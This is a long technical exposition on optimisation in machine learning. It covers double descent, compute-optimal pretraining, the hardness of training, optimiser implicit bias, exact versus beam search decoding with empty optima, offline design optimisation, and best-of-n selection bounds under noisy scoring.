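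A network can reach a very low training loss without overfitting, though. Adding layers or units to a network that already fits its training data perfectly sometimes lowers its error on new data. In a pattern called double descent, extra complexity first raises that error and then lowers it again. Some networks with zero training error therefore generalise much better than others, so it matters which one training finds.

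### Why a rougher search can learn more

Stopping training early to prevent overfitting makes sense when examples are scarce. Bottou and Bousquet also analysed the opposite case, where examples are plentiful and computing time is scarce. They found that a method worse at minimising the training loss can then produce a better model.

Full-batch gradient descent runs through every example before each step, while stochastic gradient descent uses one example per step. To bring the training loss within ρ of its minimum, the full-batch method needs a number of steps proportional to log(1/ρ), while the stochastic method needs a number proportional to 1/ρ. If all constants equal one and ρ = 0.000001, that is about 14 steps for the full-batch method and a million for the stochastic method. But each full-batch step takes n times as much computing, where n is the number of examples.

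*Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) simplifies the comparison by treating the excess loss as 1/n + ρ and leaving the approximation error aside. Suppose the budget allows the computer to process one million examples, counting repeats, and every constant is one. The best use of the budget for each method is then:

| Method | Different examples used | Estimation part, 1/n | Optimisation part, ρ | Total |
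|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | 1,000,000 | 1.0 millionths | 1.0 millionths | 2.0 millionths |
| Full batch | about 72,000 | 13.8 millionths | 1.0 millionths | 14.8 millionths |

The full-batch method uses its budget for about 14 passes over 72,000 examples, whereas the stochastic method uses a million different examples once each. Both get equally close to the lowest loss on their own training sets, but the larger set is more representative of the world.

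The original analysis assumes a convex loss and a model whose predictions are linear in its weights, and it compares upper limits on the error rather than the errors themselves. So it does not show that stochastic gradient descent outperforms the alternatives for every neural network. More generally, there is little point in minimising the training loss much more precisely than it approximates the expected loss.

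### Why language models stop before their loss is minimal

Pretraining a large language model is much closer to the second case, because developers usually run out of computing budget while the loss is still falling. More training steps would lower it further, but the same computation could instead train a larger model or cover different text.

The computing needed for pretraining is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the amount of text. Suppose, for example, that a model of size N trained on an amount of text D has an excess loss of 1/N + 1/D, and that the compute budget fixes N × D at 16. The 1/N term is the excess loss that would remain after unlimited training, and the 1/D term is the excess loss that further training could still remove.

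| Size N | Text D | Remains after unlimited training | Removable by more training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

The smallest model gets closest to its own minimum but is the worst of the four. The best choice, N = 4, stops when more training could still remove half its excess loss. Real losses follow more complicated formulas, but the same reasoning applies whenever increasing model size and adding training text both bring diminishing returns. Developers who expect heavy use of a model may still train a smaller one for longer, because it costs less to run.

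This kind of stopping differs from early stopping against overfitting, which ends training because the held-out error has begun to rise. Here the loss on unseen text is still falling, but further training would not improve the model enough to justify the extra compute. During a first pass through the text, every batch is new and the model cannot have memorised it, so its loss on the batch before the update estimates the expected loss.

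*Stop Wasting My Gradients* (2015) describes a choice between taking new examples, which reduces the estimation error, and revisiting old ones, which reduces the optimisation error. A developer who has run out of new text can only revisit old examples, and each further pass increases the risk of overfitting.

### Hard for small networks, easy for very wide ones

Training may stop short of the lowest loss by choice or because of its budget, but finding that loss can also be hard in itself. In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, Blum and Rivest studied a network with two hidden units and one output unit. Each unit outputs +1 or −1 depending on whether a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. They proved that deciding whether any weights fit a given training set is NP-complete. If an algorithm could decide this in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the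 problem's size, thousands of other problems could also be solved within such a limit, including the decision version of the travelling salesman problem. Nobody has found such an algorithm for any of them.

Their proof turns a known hard problem, set splitting, into a training set. The problem is to divide items into two teams so that no listed group is entirely on one team. With three items and the listed groups {1, 2} and {2, 3}, the training set has a negative example for each item, at (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1), and a positive example for each group, at (1,1,0) and (0,1,1). The origin is also a positive example.

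Each hidden unit defines a flat boundary, and the items whose points it cuts off from the origin form one team. If one boundary cut off items 1 and 2, it would also cut off their sum, (1,1,0), which is a positive example and must stay on the origin's side. Weights that fit the data therefore correspond to a valid split, here item 2 against items 1 and 3. Six further examples, in three extra dimensions, rule out other ways of fitting the data. The puzzle is trivial with three items, but a fast training algorithm that worked on every dataset would also solve the hardest large puzzles quickly.

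*Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (Froese and Hertrich, 2023) proves a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output a weighted sum when it is positive and zero otherwise. Training these networks is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, even when each example has only two inputs. Deciding whether the loss can be zero is already hard, and any multiple of zero is zero, so no fast algorithm can guarantee a loss within a fixed multiple of the minimum unless every NP-complete problem has a fast solution. The proof leaves open whether a fast algorithm could guarantee a loss within a fixed amount of the minimum.

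Yet engineers routinely train large networks to a loss near zero. In *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018) proved that gradient descent can do this in certain networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. The proof assumes that the weights start out random, the loss is the squared error, and no input is a multiple of another. If the hidden layer is wide enough, then with high probability the training loss shrinks towards zero by at least a fixed proportion at each step.

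The proof works because the network has so many units that none has to change much to fit the training data. A ReLU unit is active on some examples and outputs zero on others, and this pattern hardly changes when the unit's weights barely move. While the pattern stays fixed, the network's output is linear in the weights being trained, so the loss is close to convex and gradient descent can reach its minimum.

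The results do not conflict, because they concern different networks. Froese and Hertrich assume fewer hidden units than training examples. They note that a network with at least as many hidden units as examples can fit any labels, provided identical inputs have identical labels. Du and colleagues assume far more units than examples, since the width in their theorem grows with the sixth power of the number of examples. For 1,000 examples, that is on the order of 10¹⁸ units, ignoring other factors that raise it further. The hardness results also concern the worst case, and photographs or sentences need not resemble a training set built to encode a hard puzzle. Blum and Rivest pointed out that a training set that is hard for one network might be easy for another.

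Real networks lie between these extremes. *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) extends the convergence proof to networks with many layers, but notes that the required width is still unrealistic. Later proofs require less width in some settings. One proof for two-layer classifiers needs a width that grows only as a power of a logarithm, according to *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025).

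Another objection to the very wide case is that networks whose weights hardly move behave almost like linear models, so these proofs leave out most of what makes deep learning useful. Wang (2026), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures*, drops the requirement that weights stay near their starting values and covers a broad family of networks, including transformers that meet a width condition. Wang proves that, for almost every starting point, gradient descent converges to the neighbourhood of a stationary point, meaning a point where the slope is zero. Wang also proves that every stationary point outside an exceptional set of zero volume is a global minimum. This does not guarantee that training avoids the exceptional set, because single points also have zero volume.

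A squared error cannot be negative, so if training brings it to zero, the search has found a global optimum, and no proof about the search is needed. This check does not work for a language model's pretraining loss, because many different words can follow the same text. The lowest possible loss is therefore above zero, and nobody knows its value.

### How the optimiser chooses between equal solutions

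A network with more weights than it needs can usually reach the lowest training loss with many different weight settings. Some of these settings are equivalent, such as those that differ only in the order of the units, but others behave differently on new inputs. The objective gives them all the same score, so something else determines which one training returns.

A model with two weights might predict w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and have only one training example, with inputs (1, 2) and target 5. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit that example perfectly, including (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2). The problem is underdetermined because it has two unknowns and only one equation.

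With the loss ½(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)², the gradient is

(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5) × (1, 2)

The gradient is always a multiple of the training input (1, 2), so every step of gradient descent moves the weights along that direction. From (0, 0) with a step size of 0.1, the first step reaches (0.5, 1), where the prediction is 2.5, and the second reaches (0.75, 1.5), where the prediction is 3.75. Each step halves the remaining error, and the weights approach (1, 2).

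Of all the weights that fit, (1, 2) has the smallest norm, or distance from the origin. This is because the perfect solutions form a line at right angles to the direction (1, 2), and the shortest route from a point to a line meets it at a right angle. The same argument works for a linear model with any number of weights and examples. Gradient descent from zero can only add up multiples of the training inputs, so the perfect solution it reaches is the one with the smallest norm, even though the loss includes no preference for small weights.

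A different start or optimiser gives a different solution. Sign descent, a simplified relative of Adam, moves every weight by the same amount and uses only the sign of each slope to choose the direction. From (0, 0) it keeps the two weights equal, and with steps that shrink over time it settles at (1.67, 1.67). Of all the perfect solutions, this one keeps the larger of the two weights as small as possible.

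| Method and start | Final weights | Norm | Largest weight | Prediction for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from (0, 0) | (1, 2) | 2.24 | 2 | 1 |
| Gradient descent from (3, 0) | (3.4, 0.8) | 3.49 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Sign descent from (0, 0) | (1.67, 1.67) | 2.36 | 1.67 | 1.67 |

All three models predict 5 for the training example, but their predictions differ for the new input (1, 0). The training data cannot show which is right. Researchers call an optimiser's preference among equally good solutions its implicit bias. Whether this bias helps depends on the task. If only the first input mattered, the correct weights would be (5, 0), which none of the three models has.

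Some of this carries over to neural networks. *The Dynamics of Gradient Descent for Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2021) finds that gradient descent on a very wide network with one hidden layer also converges to a certain minimum-norm solution. For stochastic gradient descent, *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) summarises earlier work showing that, for small steps, the average path stays close to the path that minimises a slightly different loss. This loss includes an added penalty on the size of the batch gradients, and the penalty's strength is proportional to the step size divided by the batch size. Changing either setting to speed up training therefore also changes the solutions that training tends to reach.

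### Comparisons of optimisers

In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers have paid too much attention to how fast optimisers converge and too little to which solutions they reach. They want engineers to choose an optimiser partly for the kind of solution it favours, much as engineers choose a network's architecture.

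Experiments with Adam and Muon support the first half of that argument. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) shows on a small linear regression problem that sign descent and Muon reach different solutions. Sign descent favours solutions whose largest weight is small, as in the example above, while Muon favours solutions with a small spectral norm, which is the most that a matrix of weights can stretch any input.

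*Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) also shows this difference in trained networks. It compares Muon with AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. AdamW produces weight matrices that are much stronger in a few directions than in the rest, whereas Muon spreads the strength more evenly. But the study also found paths between an AdamW network and a Muon network along which the loss stays low while the weight matrices change from one pattern to the other.

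It is less clear how much these differences matter in use. *Nexus* (2026) plots the loss on later tasks against the pretraining loss for several optimisers. Muon showed no advantage beyond what its pretraining loss explained. But the paper's own method did better on later tasks than AdamW at the same pretraining loss, so models with equal pretraining losses are not always equally useful.

Muon generally lowers the pretraining loss faster than AdamW. But in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) found that with enough pretraining data, the AdamW models did better after fine-tuning, a further round of training on a narrower task. The larger the model, the less data per weight AdamW needed to overtake Muon.

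The researchers explain this by treating fine-tuning as a disturbance to the scores that a model gives to possible next words. A model withstands the disturbance better if the correct word's score is well above the others, relative to how widely the wrong words' scores are spread. Muon did better on this measure with little pretraining data and AdamW did better with a lot, which matches the fine-tuning results. The researchers proved this shift towards AdamW, but only for a much simpler setting with a linear model, a single update and plain gradient descent in place of AdamW.

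These findings are compatible with those of *Nexus*, because differences that have little effect on a pretrained model may matter once further training changes its weights. A developer who plans to fine-tune a model therefore cannot safely choose its optimiser by pretraining loss alone.

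## When exact search returns worse answers than approximate search

Engineers who train a large language model rarely know how far its final loss is from the lowest possible loss. A search over a trained model's outputs can be easier to check, because researchers can sometimes find the true optimum and compare it with what an ordinary search returns. In machine translation, the true optimum turned out to be a much worse translation than the one ordinary search found.

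### Greedy, beam and exact search

A translation model takes a source sentence and assigns a probability to every token (a word or word fragment) that could come next in the translation. One token is an end marker, which closes the sentence. The probability of a whole translation is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Decoding is the search for an output, and its usual objective is the most probable translation. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more possible translations of up to 20 tokens than atoms in the observable universe, so no program can check them all.

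Greedy search takes the most probable token at each step. Beam search keeps several partial sequences, extends each by every possible token, keeps the most probable results, and repeats. The number it keeps is the beam width.

Suppose a model has to translate a short German sentence about a dog. For the first token, it gives "A" a probability of 50%, "The" 40%, and the end marker 10%. The most likely next token is "dog", with a probability of 30% after "A" and 50% after "The". In both cases, "barks" follows with a probability of 40%, and the sentence then ends.

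| Search | Output | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | A dog barks | 0.50 × 0.30 × 0.40 = 6% |
| Beam, width 2 | The dog barks | 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 8% |
| Exact | (nothing) | 10% |

Beam search beats greedy search here because it keeps "The" as well as "A". It misses the optimum, an empty translation, because the end marker ranks third at the first step and the beam keeps only two candidates.

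Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, built an exact depth-first search that is guaranteed to find the optimum. It extends one beginning at a time. Each added token multiplies the beginning's probability by a number below one, so the probability can only fall. Once the search has found a complete translation with a probability of 10%, that becomes the threshold, and the search can drop any beginning below it, such as "A hound" at 5%, together with all its continuations. The first threshold is the score of beam search's output. The search also tries the end marker first at every step, which often raises the threshold early.

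They ran all three methods on 2,169 English news sentences, using a Transformer trained to translate into German. They measured quality with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100, with higher scores being better. BLEU counts the short word sequences that an output shares with a human translation and penalises outputs that are too short.

| Search | BLEU | Length relative to human translation | Missed the optimum | Empty outputs |
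|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam, width 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

Beam search produced slightly better translations than greedy search, but exact search produced far worse ones, because the model's most probable translation was empty for more than half the sentences. A beam width of 100 took ten times as long as a width of 10 and still missed the most probable translation in 53.6% of sentences, but BLEU was already falling because the outputs were getting too short.

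Other kinds of network had the same problem. Even with a larger and highly tuned Transformer, the highest-scoring output was empty for 25.8% of the sentences. The problem was most common with long sentences. In the main experiment, the highest-scoring output was empty for almost every source sentence of more than 40 tokens.

### How much of the fault is length

A full translation needs many tokens, each of which lowers its probability, while an empty one needs only the end marker. Stahlberg and Byrne tested the effect of this bias towards short outputs by restricting translation length. The restrictions made exact search slower, so they ran these tests on only part of the test set.

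They first required each translation to be longer than a quarter of the source sentence. This removed the empty outputs, but many of the new optima were still only 0.3 to 0.5 times as long as the source. They then tried fixing the exact length, and also length normalisation, which divides a translation's log probability by its length. The results below come from the 48.3% of sentences used for these comparisons.

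| Search | BLEU | Relative length |
|---|---|---|
| Beam, width 10 | 37.0 | 1.00 |
| Exact, any length | 27.2 | 0.74 |
| Exact, same length as the beam output | 37.0 | 1.00 |
| Exact, same length as the human translation | 37.9 | 1.01 |
| Beam, width 10, with length normalisation | 36.3 | 1.03 |
| Exact, with length normalisation | 36.4 | 1.03 |

On these sentences, exact search scored 9.8 points lower than beam search, and constraining the output length closed the whole gap, so length bias explains nearly all of the loss. The best result used the length of the human translation, which a working translation system would not have. Length normalisation recovered most of the loss but left exact search slightly behind ordinary beam search, and Stahlberg and Byrne conclude that it does not fix the underlying model.

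The half of the test set missing from this table probably contains many of the longest sentences, since those take longest to search. The longest sentences are also the most likely to have an empty optimum, so the table may understate any faults unrelated to length.

### Search error and model error

A search error occurs when the decoder misses the output the model scores highest. A model error occurs when the model scores a worse output above a better one. In the dog example, scoring the empty translation above "The dog barks" is a model error, and beam search makes a search error by missing the empty translation. The search error prevents the model error from affecting the result, so the user gets a good translation.

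Researchers had earlier thought search errors were rare. In *Analyzing Neural MT Search and Model Performance*, Niehues, Cho and colleagues (2017) took the 50 best outputs that beam search found for each of several systems. They checked whether a model scored any output from a stronger system's list higher than its own choice. On one task this happened in only 2.5% of cases, and they concluded that existing search methods were good enough. But every list came from beam search, so the comparison could not reveal outputs that beam search discarded in all the systems.

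Ordinary quality scores can hide large model errors. In *Digging Errors in NMT*, Yan, Wu and colleagues (2021) extended exact search to find a model's ten most probable translations. For 64.7% of sentences, their standard English–German model's most probable translation was empty. Without label smoothing, a training technique that reserves a little probability for every token, the figure fell to 34.85%. When they instead added machine-made translations of the training sentences to the training data, it fell to 0.93%. Yet the three models had similar BLEU scores of 27.2, 26.8 and 28.1.

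Yan and colleagues also warn against judging a model by its single most probable output. Standard models ranked their ten most probable translations by quality about as well as a random ordering would. A model can therefore stop assigning the highest probability to empty translations and still rank its other high-probability translations poorly.

It might seem lucky that beam search makes the right mistakes, but there is a pattern to them. Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, showed that beam search is an exact search for a different objective. For greedy search, the simplest case, that objective is

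log p(y) − λR(y)

Here p(y) is the probability of translation y. The penalty R(y) is the sum, over all steps, of the squared difference between the surprise of the chosen token (−log of its probability) and that of the most probable token available at that step. As the weight λ grows without limit, the best translation under this objective becomes the one greedy search returns. A similar penalty on sets of translations gives beam search.

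The dog example shows the effect of the penalty:

| Output | log p | R | Score with λ = 1 | Score with λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | −2.30 | 2.59 | −4.89 | −28.2 |
| The dog barks | −2.53 | 0.05 | −2.58 | −3.0 |
| A dog barks | −2.81 | 0 | −2.81 | −2.8 |

An empty translation needs one very surprising step at the start, so even a modest penalty on such steps rules it out. Meister and colleagues tested this on English–French translation. Ordinary beam search scored 36.4 BLEU with a width of 5 but only 14.7 with a width of 500. With their penalties added to the objective, the score at a width of 500 stayed near 36. A thorough search did little harm once the objective included the preference against surprising steps that a narrow beam had imposed by accident.

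### Whether the most probable output was ever the right target

Stahlberg and Byrne treat the empty optimum as a serious failure of the model. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, place more of the blame on the objective. They argue that a translation model describes a range of possible translations, and that one can learn little about the rest from its single most probable output (the mode).

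Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model gives the empty translation a probability of 0.1% and divides the remaining 99.9% equally among 1,000 good translations. Each good translation then has a probability of 0.0999%, so the empty one is the most probable. But a translation drawn at random from this model would be good 999 times in 1,000.

Eikema and Aziz found something similar in real models by drawing 1,000 random translations for each source sentence. The draws included at least one empty translation for 2.8% to 33.3% of sentences, depending on the language pair and the kind of text. For those sentences, only about 1.2 of the 1,000 draws were empty on average. The random translations also matched the lengths of human ones fairly well, whereas beam search outputs tended to be too short. For news text translated between English and German, the 1,000 draws included the beam search output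 for fewer than half the sentences.

The most probable sequence can also be atypical when nothing is wrong with the model. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) uses the example of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. In ten flips, the most probable sequence is ten heads, with a probability of 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%. Each sequence with seven heads and three tails has a probability of only 0.22%, but there are 120 of them, with a combined probability of 27%. Someone asked to produce a realistic run of ten flips should therefore include some tails.

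Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, propose that good text resembles a realistic run of flips in this respect. They measure a text's information content as −log of its probability and predict that people will prefer texts whose information content is close to the model's average. Ratings of English stories and summaries supported this: human-written texts and the best-rated machine texts clustered around the average, while the worst-rated machine texts tended to have much less information. Repetition is an extreme case of low information. As *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) notes, language models often give a repeated phrase a higher probability each time it recurs, so a search for high probability can end in a loop that adds no new information.

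If the most probable output is the wrong target, decoding needs a different objective. Eikema and Aziz used minimum Bayes risk decoding, which draws several translations and chooses the one most similar to the others on average. An empty translation scores badly because it resembles none of them. Choosing the most probable output is the special case in which only an exact match counts as similar, so a translation that differs by one word gets no credit.

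With 30 draws per sentence, the method scored higher than beam search on the Nepali and Sinhala test texts (26.0 to 24.3) but lower on the German ones (34.4 to 37.1). These scores use METEOR, another measure of similarity to a human translation. The method had an advantage in this comparison because it also used METEOR to choose its outputs.

Stahlberg and Kumar (2022), in *Jam or Cream First?*, tested a different remedy. In an ordinary model, the probabilities of all translations must add up to one, so two equally good translations can have at most 50% each. Stahlberg and Kumar instead trained models to score each token separately on whether it is an acceptable continuation, so several tokens can score close to one at the same time.

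In six translation directions, switching from beam search to exact search lowered the scores of ordinary models by 4.9 to 23.8 BLEU points and those of the new models by 0.2 to 2.3. For English to German, exact search scored 15.6 with the ordinary model and 37.2 with the new one. The remedy depends on a setting that controls how strongly training lowers the probability of tokens missing from the human translation. When training lowered it strongly, exact search again produced translations that were too short.

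These results suggest that both readings are partly right. An empty translation is never good, so the model is wrong to give it any noticeable probability. But when many good translations split the probability, each can end up less probable than the empty one, even if the model's error is small. A search for the single most probable output then returns the empty translation.

### The exact optima of later language models

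Even a perfectly trained model can give a bad output the highest probability if its training data contains a few errors. In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) suppose that a fraction ε of the training examples are errors, spread evenly over ten bad outputs, and that the rest are spread evenly over N good ones. A bad output becomes the most probable once ε/10 exceeds (1 − ε)/N. For a simple sentence with 20 good translations, the threshold is ε = 1/3. For the abstract of a scientific paper, with perhaps 2¹⁰⁰ good versions, it is about 8 × 10⁻³⁰, so one error in a trillion examples would be far more than enough.

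Searching for high-probability outputs helps with other kinds of error. Suppose the training data consists of good 100-word stories, but each word has a 10% chance of being misspelled. Random outputs from a perfect model would contain ten mistakes on average, and fewer than 3 in 100,000 would contain none. The most probable output would have no mistakes, because each word is more likely to be spelled correctly than not.

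Yoshida and colleagues then ran exact search on several models, including three versions of LLaMA with 7 billion weights each. Two of them, Alpaca and Guanaco, had further training to follow instructions.

| Model | Task | Empty optimum |
|---|---|---|
| MarianMT | Chinese–English translation | 57.7% |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | Completing stories | 28.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | Following instructions | 70.7% |
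| Alpaca | Following instructions | 16% |
| Guanaco | Following instructions | 7.7% |

The effect also appeared in language models much larger than the translation model. Further training on full answers made empty optima less common, but other bad optima remained. Guanaco's optimum was often a piece of the prompt, and for 46 of 1,000 prompts Alpaca's was a tag meaning "no output". LLaMA gave its highest probability to a real answer mostly when the prompt asked for a single fact. Open-ended requests, which have many good answers, were more likely to have an empty optimum.

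Better outputs may rank just below the bad optimum. In one example from the translation model, the empty output was about five times as probable as "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people." When Yoshida and colleagues fixed the length, exact search almost always found fluent and relevant text, as long as that length allowed a complete sentence. This agrees with Stahlberg and Byrne's result for fixed lengths and counts against the idea that highly probable text is always dull or degenerate, although these searches covered only outputs of up to 12 tokens. Eikema and Aziz cite a study of longer, open-ended text in which quality fell once probability passed a certain point, even when the length was fixed.

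*Making the Most of your Model* (2024) agrees with Eikema and Aziz that a model should not be judged by its mode, but still looks for ways to use high-probability search. One way is to rule out known kinds of bad output first. Yoshida and colleagues did this for LLaMA-7B by adding a classifier that steered beam search away from outputs a reward model had scored poorly. Human raters preferred the steered outputs in 55.0% of comparisons and the ordinary beam search outputs in 30.5%.

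The team lacked the computing resources to test the largest public models of 2023, so these rates may not apply to current systems. Users would rarely see such optima anyway, because developers usually generate text by sampling from the model's probabilities rather than searching for the most probable output.

### Designs that a learned predictor overrates

Engineers can run into the same problem when they search for a physical design. In offline model-based optimisation, they have records of past designs and their performance, but they cannot test new designs during the search. They train a network to predict a design's performance, then look for the design with the highest prediction. They usually use gradient ascent, which works like gradient descent but increases the objective instead of decreasing it. Here it changes the numbers that describe the design rather than the network's weights.

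Suppose a company has built small robots with legs of 3, 4 and 5 cm, and they walked at 1, 6 and 9 cm per second. A straight line fitted to these speeds rises by 4 cm per second for every extra centimetre of leg. In reality, speed peaks at a leg length of 6 cm and then falls, because longer legs make the robot unstable.

| Leg length | Predicted speed | True speed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cm (best on record) | 9.3 | 9 |
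| 6 cm | 13.3 | 10 |
| 7 cm | 17.3 | 9 |
| 8 cm | 21.3 | 6 |
| 9 cm | 25.3 | 1 |

A search that stops after 1 cm finds a better robot than any on record, but one that continues to 9 cm finds a much worse robot, even though its predicted performance is much higher. The predictor is accurate for the designs in the records, but the search moves away from those designs.

Real design problems have far more dimensions in which a search can go wrong. *Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022) collects eight test problems. One has records of 21,263 superconducting materials, each described by 86 numbers. Another has only 3,200 records of robot controllers, each described by 5,126 numbers. Keeping the search very close to the records would avoid most prediction errors, but it would also rule out most improvements. A search can still succeed by combining good features from different records.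 In a simple two-number problem, plain gradient ascent found a design much better than any on record by combining a good first number with a good second one.

In *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021), Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues change the predictor instead of shortening the search. During training, they repeatedly start from recorded designs and take 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current predictor. They then train the predictor to give lower values to the resulting designs and higher values to the recorded ones, while still fitting the measured results. In the robot example, this would lower the prediction for 9 cm legs before the engineers started their search. If the correction is too strong, the predictor rates every new design poorly and the search stays at the recorded designs.

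The method did best on four of seven problems and outperformed the best earlier method by a factor of 1.16 overall, a useful gain.

Scores on such benchmarks can also mislead. Making and measuring every proposed superconductor would be too expensive, so *Design-Bench* scores the proposals with a second learned predictor. It ranks known materials well, with a rank correlation of 0.92 on materials held out from its training. But it too could overrate a material unlike any on record, so a high score does not prove that the material would work.

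## How picking the top score selects for error

The robot with 9 cm legs had the highest predicted speed because the predictor overestimated how fast it was. We can calculate the size of this effect in best-of-n sampling, the simplest kind of search, because the strength of the search depends only on n, the number of outputs the developer chooses from.

### How far selection moves the outputs

Keeping the best of n outputs makes some outputs more probable and others less so. KL divergence measures the size of this change. Each output has a log ratio, which is the log of its probability after selection divided by its probability before, and the KL divergence is the average log ratio over the outputs that selection returns. With natural logs, its unit is the nat.

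Suppose a policy answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability, and "yes" always scores higher. The best of two answers is "yes" 75% of the time, because "no" wins only if both draws are "no". The KL divergence of this best-of-two distribution from the original policy is 0.75 × log(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 × log(0.25/0.5), or 0.13 nats.

When a policy's outputs vary as much as long texts do, a short formula gives the KL divergence K of best-of-n:

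K = log n − (n − 1)/n

To derive the formula for K, let u be the share of the policy's outputs that score below a given output. For a random output, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The winner's u falls below a given level only if all n draws do, which has probability uⁿ. Selection therefore multiplies the probability density at u by n·uⁿ⁻¹, and K is the winner's average of log n + (n − 1) log u. For the winner, uⁿ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its log averages −1 and log u averages −1/n. Substituting this average gives K = log n − (n − 1)/n.

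The result is 1.40 nats for n = 10, 3.62 for n = 100 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. Each tenfold increase in n adds about 2.3 nats, so each additional nat requires more draws than the last.

Researchers often treated the formula as exact until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that it is only an upper limit. The formula overstates the change when the same output can turn up more than once. In the yes/no example, it gives 0.19 nats for n = 2 instead of 0.13. It also grows without limit as n rises, but the true figure cannot exceed log 2 (0.69) because selection can at most double the probability of "yes". Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved that the formula is exact under certain conditions when scores vary continuously.

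Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, proposed a different measure in *Measuring Optimization Power*. It is the fraction of all possible outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the search reached, expressed in bits. An outcome in the top 1/1,024 counts as 10 bits, because halving the set of outcomes ten times leaves 1/1,024 of it.

The two measures grow at the same rate but differ by a roughly constant amount. The winner of 1,000 draws averages 10.8 bits on Yudkowsky's measure, while the KL divergence is 8.5 bits (5.91 nats). Part of the difference is luck, which affects his measure because it is calculated from one outcome, whereas KL divergence compares two sets of probabilities. A single random output averages 1.4 bits on his measure, although no selection has taken place and the KL divergence is zero.

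### The most that selection can gain

A given amount of KL divergence limits how much selection can raise the average score. If the policy's scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, K nats of KL divergence can raise the average by at most σ√(2K). This limit applies to every way of changing the policy's probabilities, including reinforcement learning.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, give a short proof. Let P be the policy after selection and Q the policy before. For any number f that depends on the output,

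average of f under P ≤ K + log(average of eᶠ under Q)

This holds because the average of f under P, minus K, is the average under P of log(eᶠ × Q/P). The average of a log is never more than the log of the average, and the average of eᶠ × Q/P under P is at most the average of eᶠ under Q.

Now let f be t times the amount by which a score exceeds the policy's original average, where t is any positive number. For a normal distribution, the last term of the inequality is then t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

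average gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where each part equals σ√(K/2). Together they make σ√(2K).

Best-of-n comes close to this limit. The table uses standard normal scores, which have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| n | K in nats | Winner's average score | Limit √(2K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.54 | 1.67 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 2.69 |
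| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.44 |

The gain grows roughly with the square root of the number of nats, so doubling it takes about four times as many nats. Doubling the gain from 1,000 draws would therefore take more than 3 billion draws.

The proof also holds when f is an output's true value rather than its score, so K nats of selection can raise the average true value by at most √(2K) of its standard deviations. The actual gain depends on the scorer.

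Aouad and colleagues also derive a limit from the scorer's training data. In their model, true values are independent and normally distributed, and the scorer is trained on M comparisons between pairs of outputs. These comparisons cover at most 2M outputs and give the scorer no information about the rest. Even if every compared output is relevant to the prompt, the average gain in true value cannot exceed σ√(2 log(1 + 2M)). For 100 comparisons, this limit is 3.3σ. Reaching it takes at least 5.3 nats, and using more nats cannot raise it.

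### Independent noise

Suppose an output's score is its true value plus an error, and the two are independent and standard normal. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, so the winner's average score is √2 times the figure in the previous table.

| n | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
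| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

On average, the true value is half the score because the true value and the error have the same distribution. They add up to 4.58 and neither is expected to be larger, so each averages 2.29. Errors average zero across all outputs, but the output with the highest score usually has a positive error, because a positive error raises an output's score.

The shortfall grows with n, but so does the true value of the chosen output, and the output with the highest score is still the best choice. But noise makes the search inefficient. Choosing from 1,000 outputs with this scorer yields about the same true value as choosing from 56 with a perfect one.

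The same reasoning works for other amounts of noise. If true values have average μ and variance v, and independent errors have average zero and variance e, then among outputs with score s the average true value is

μ + (s − μ) × v/(v + e)

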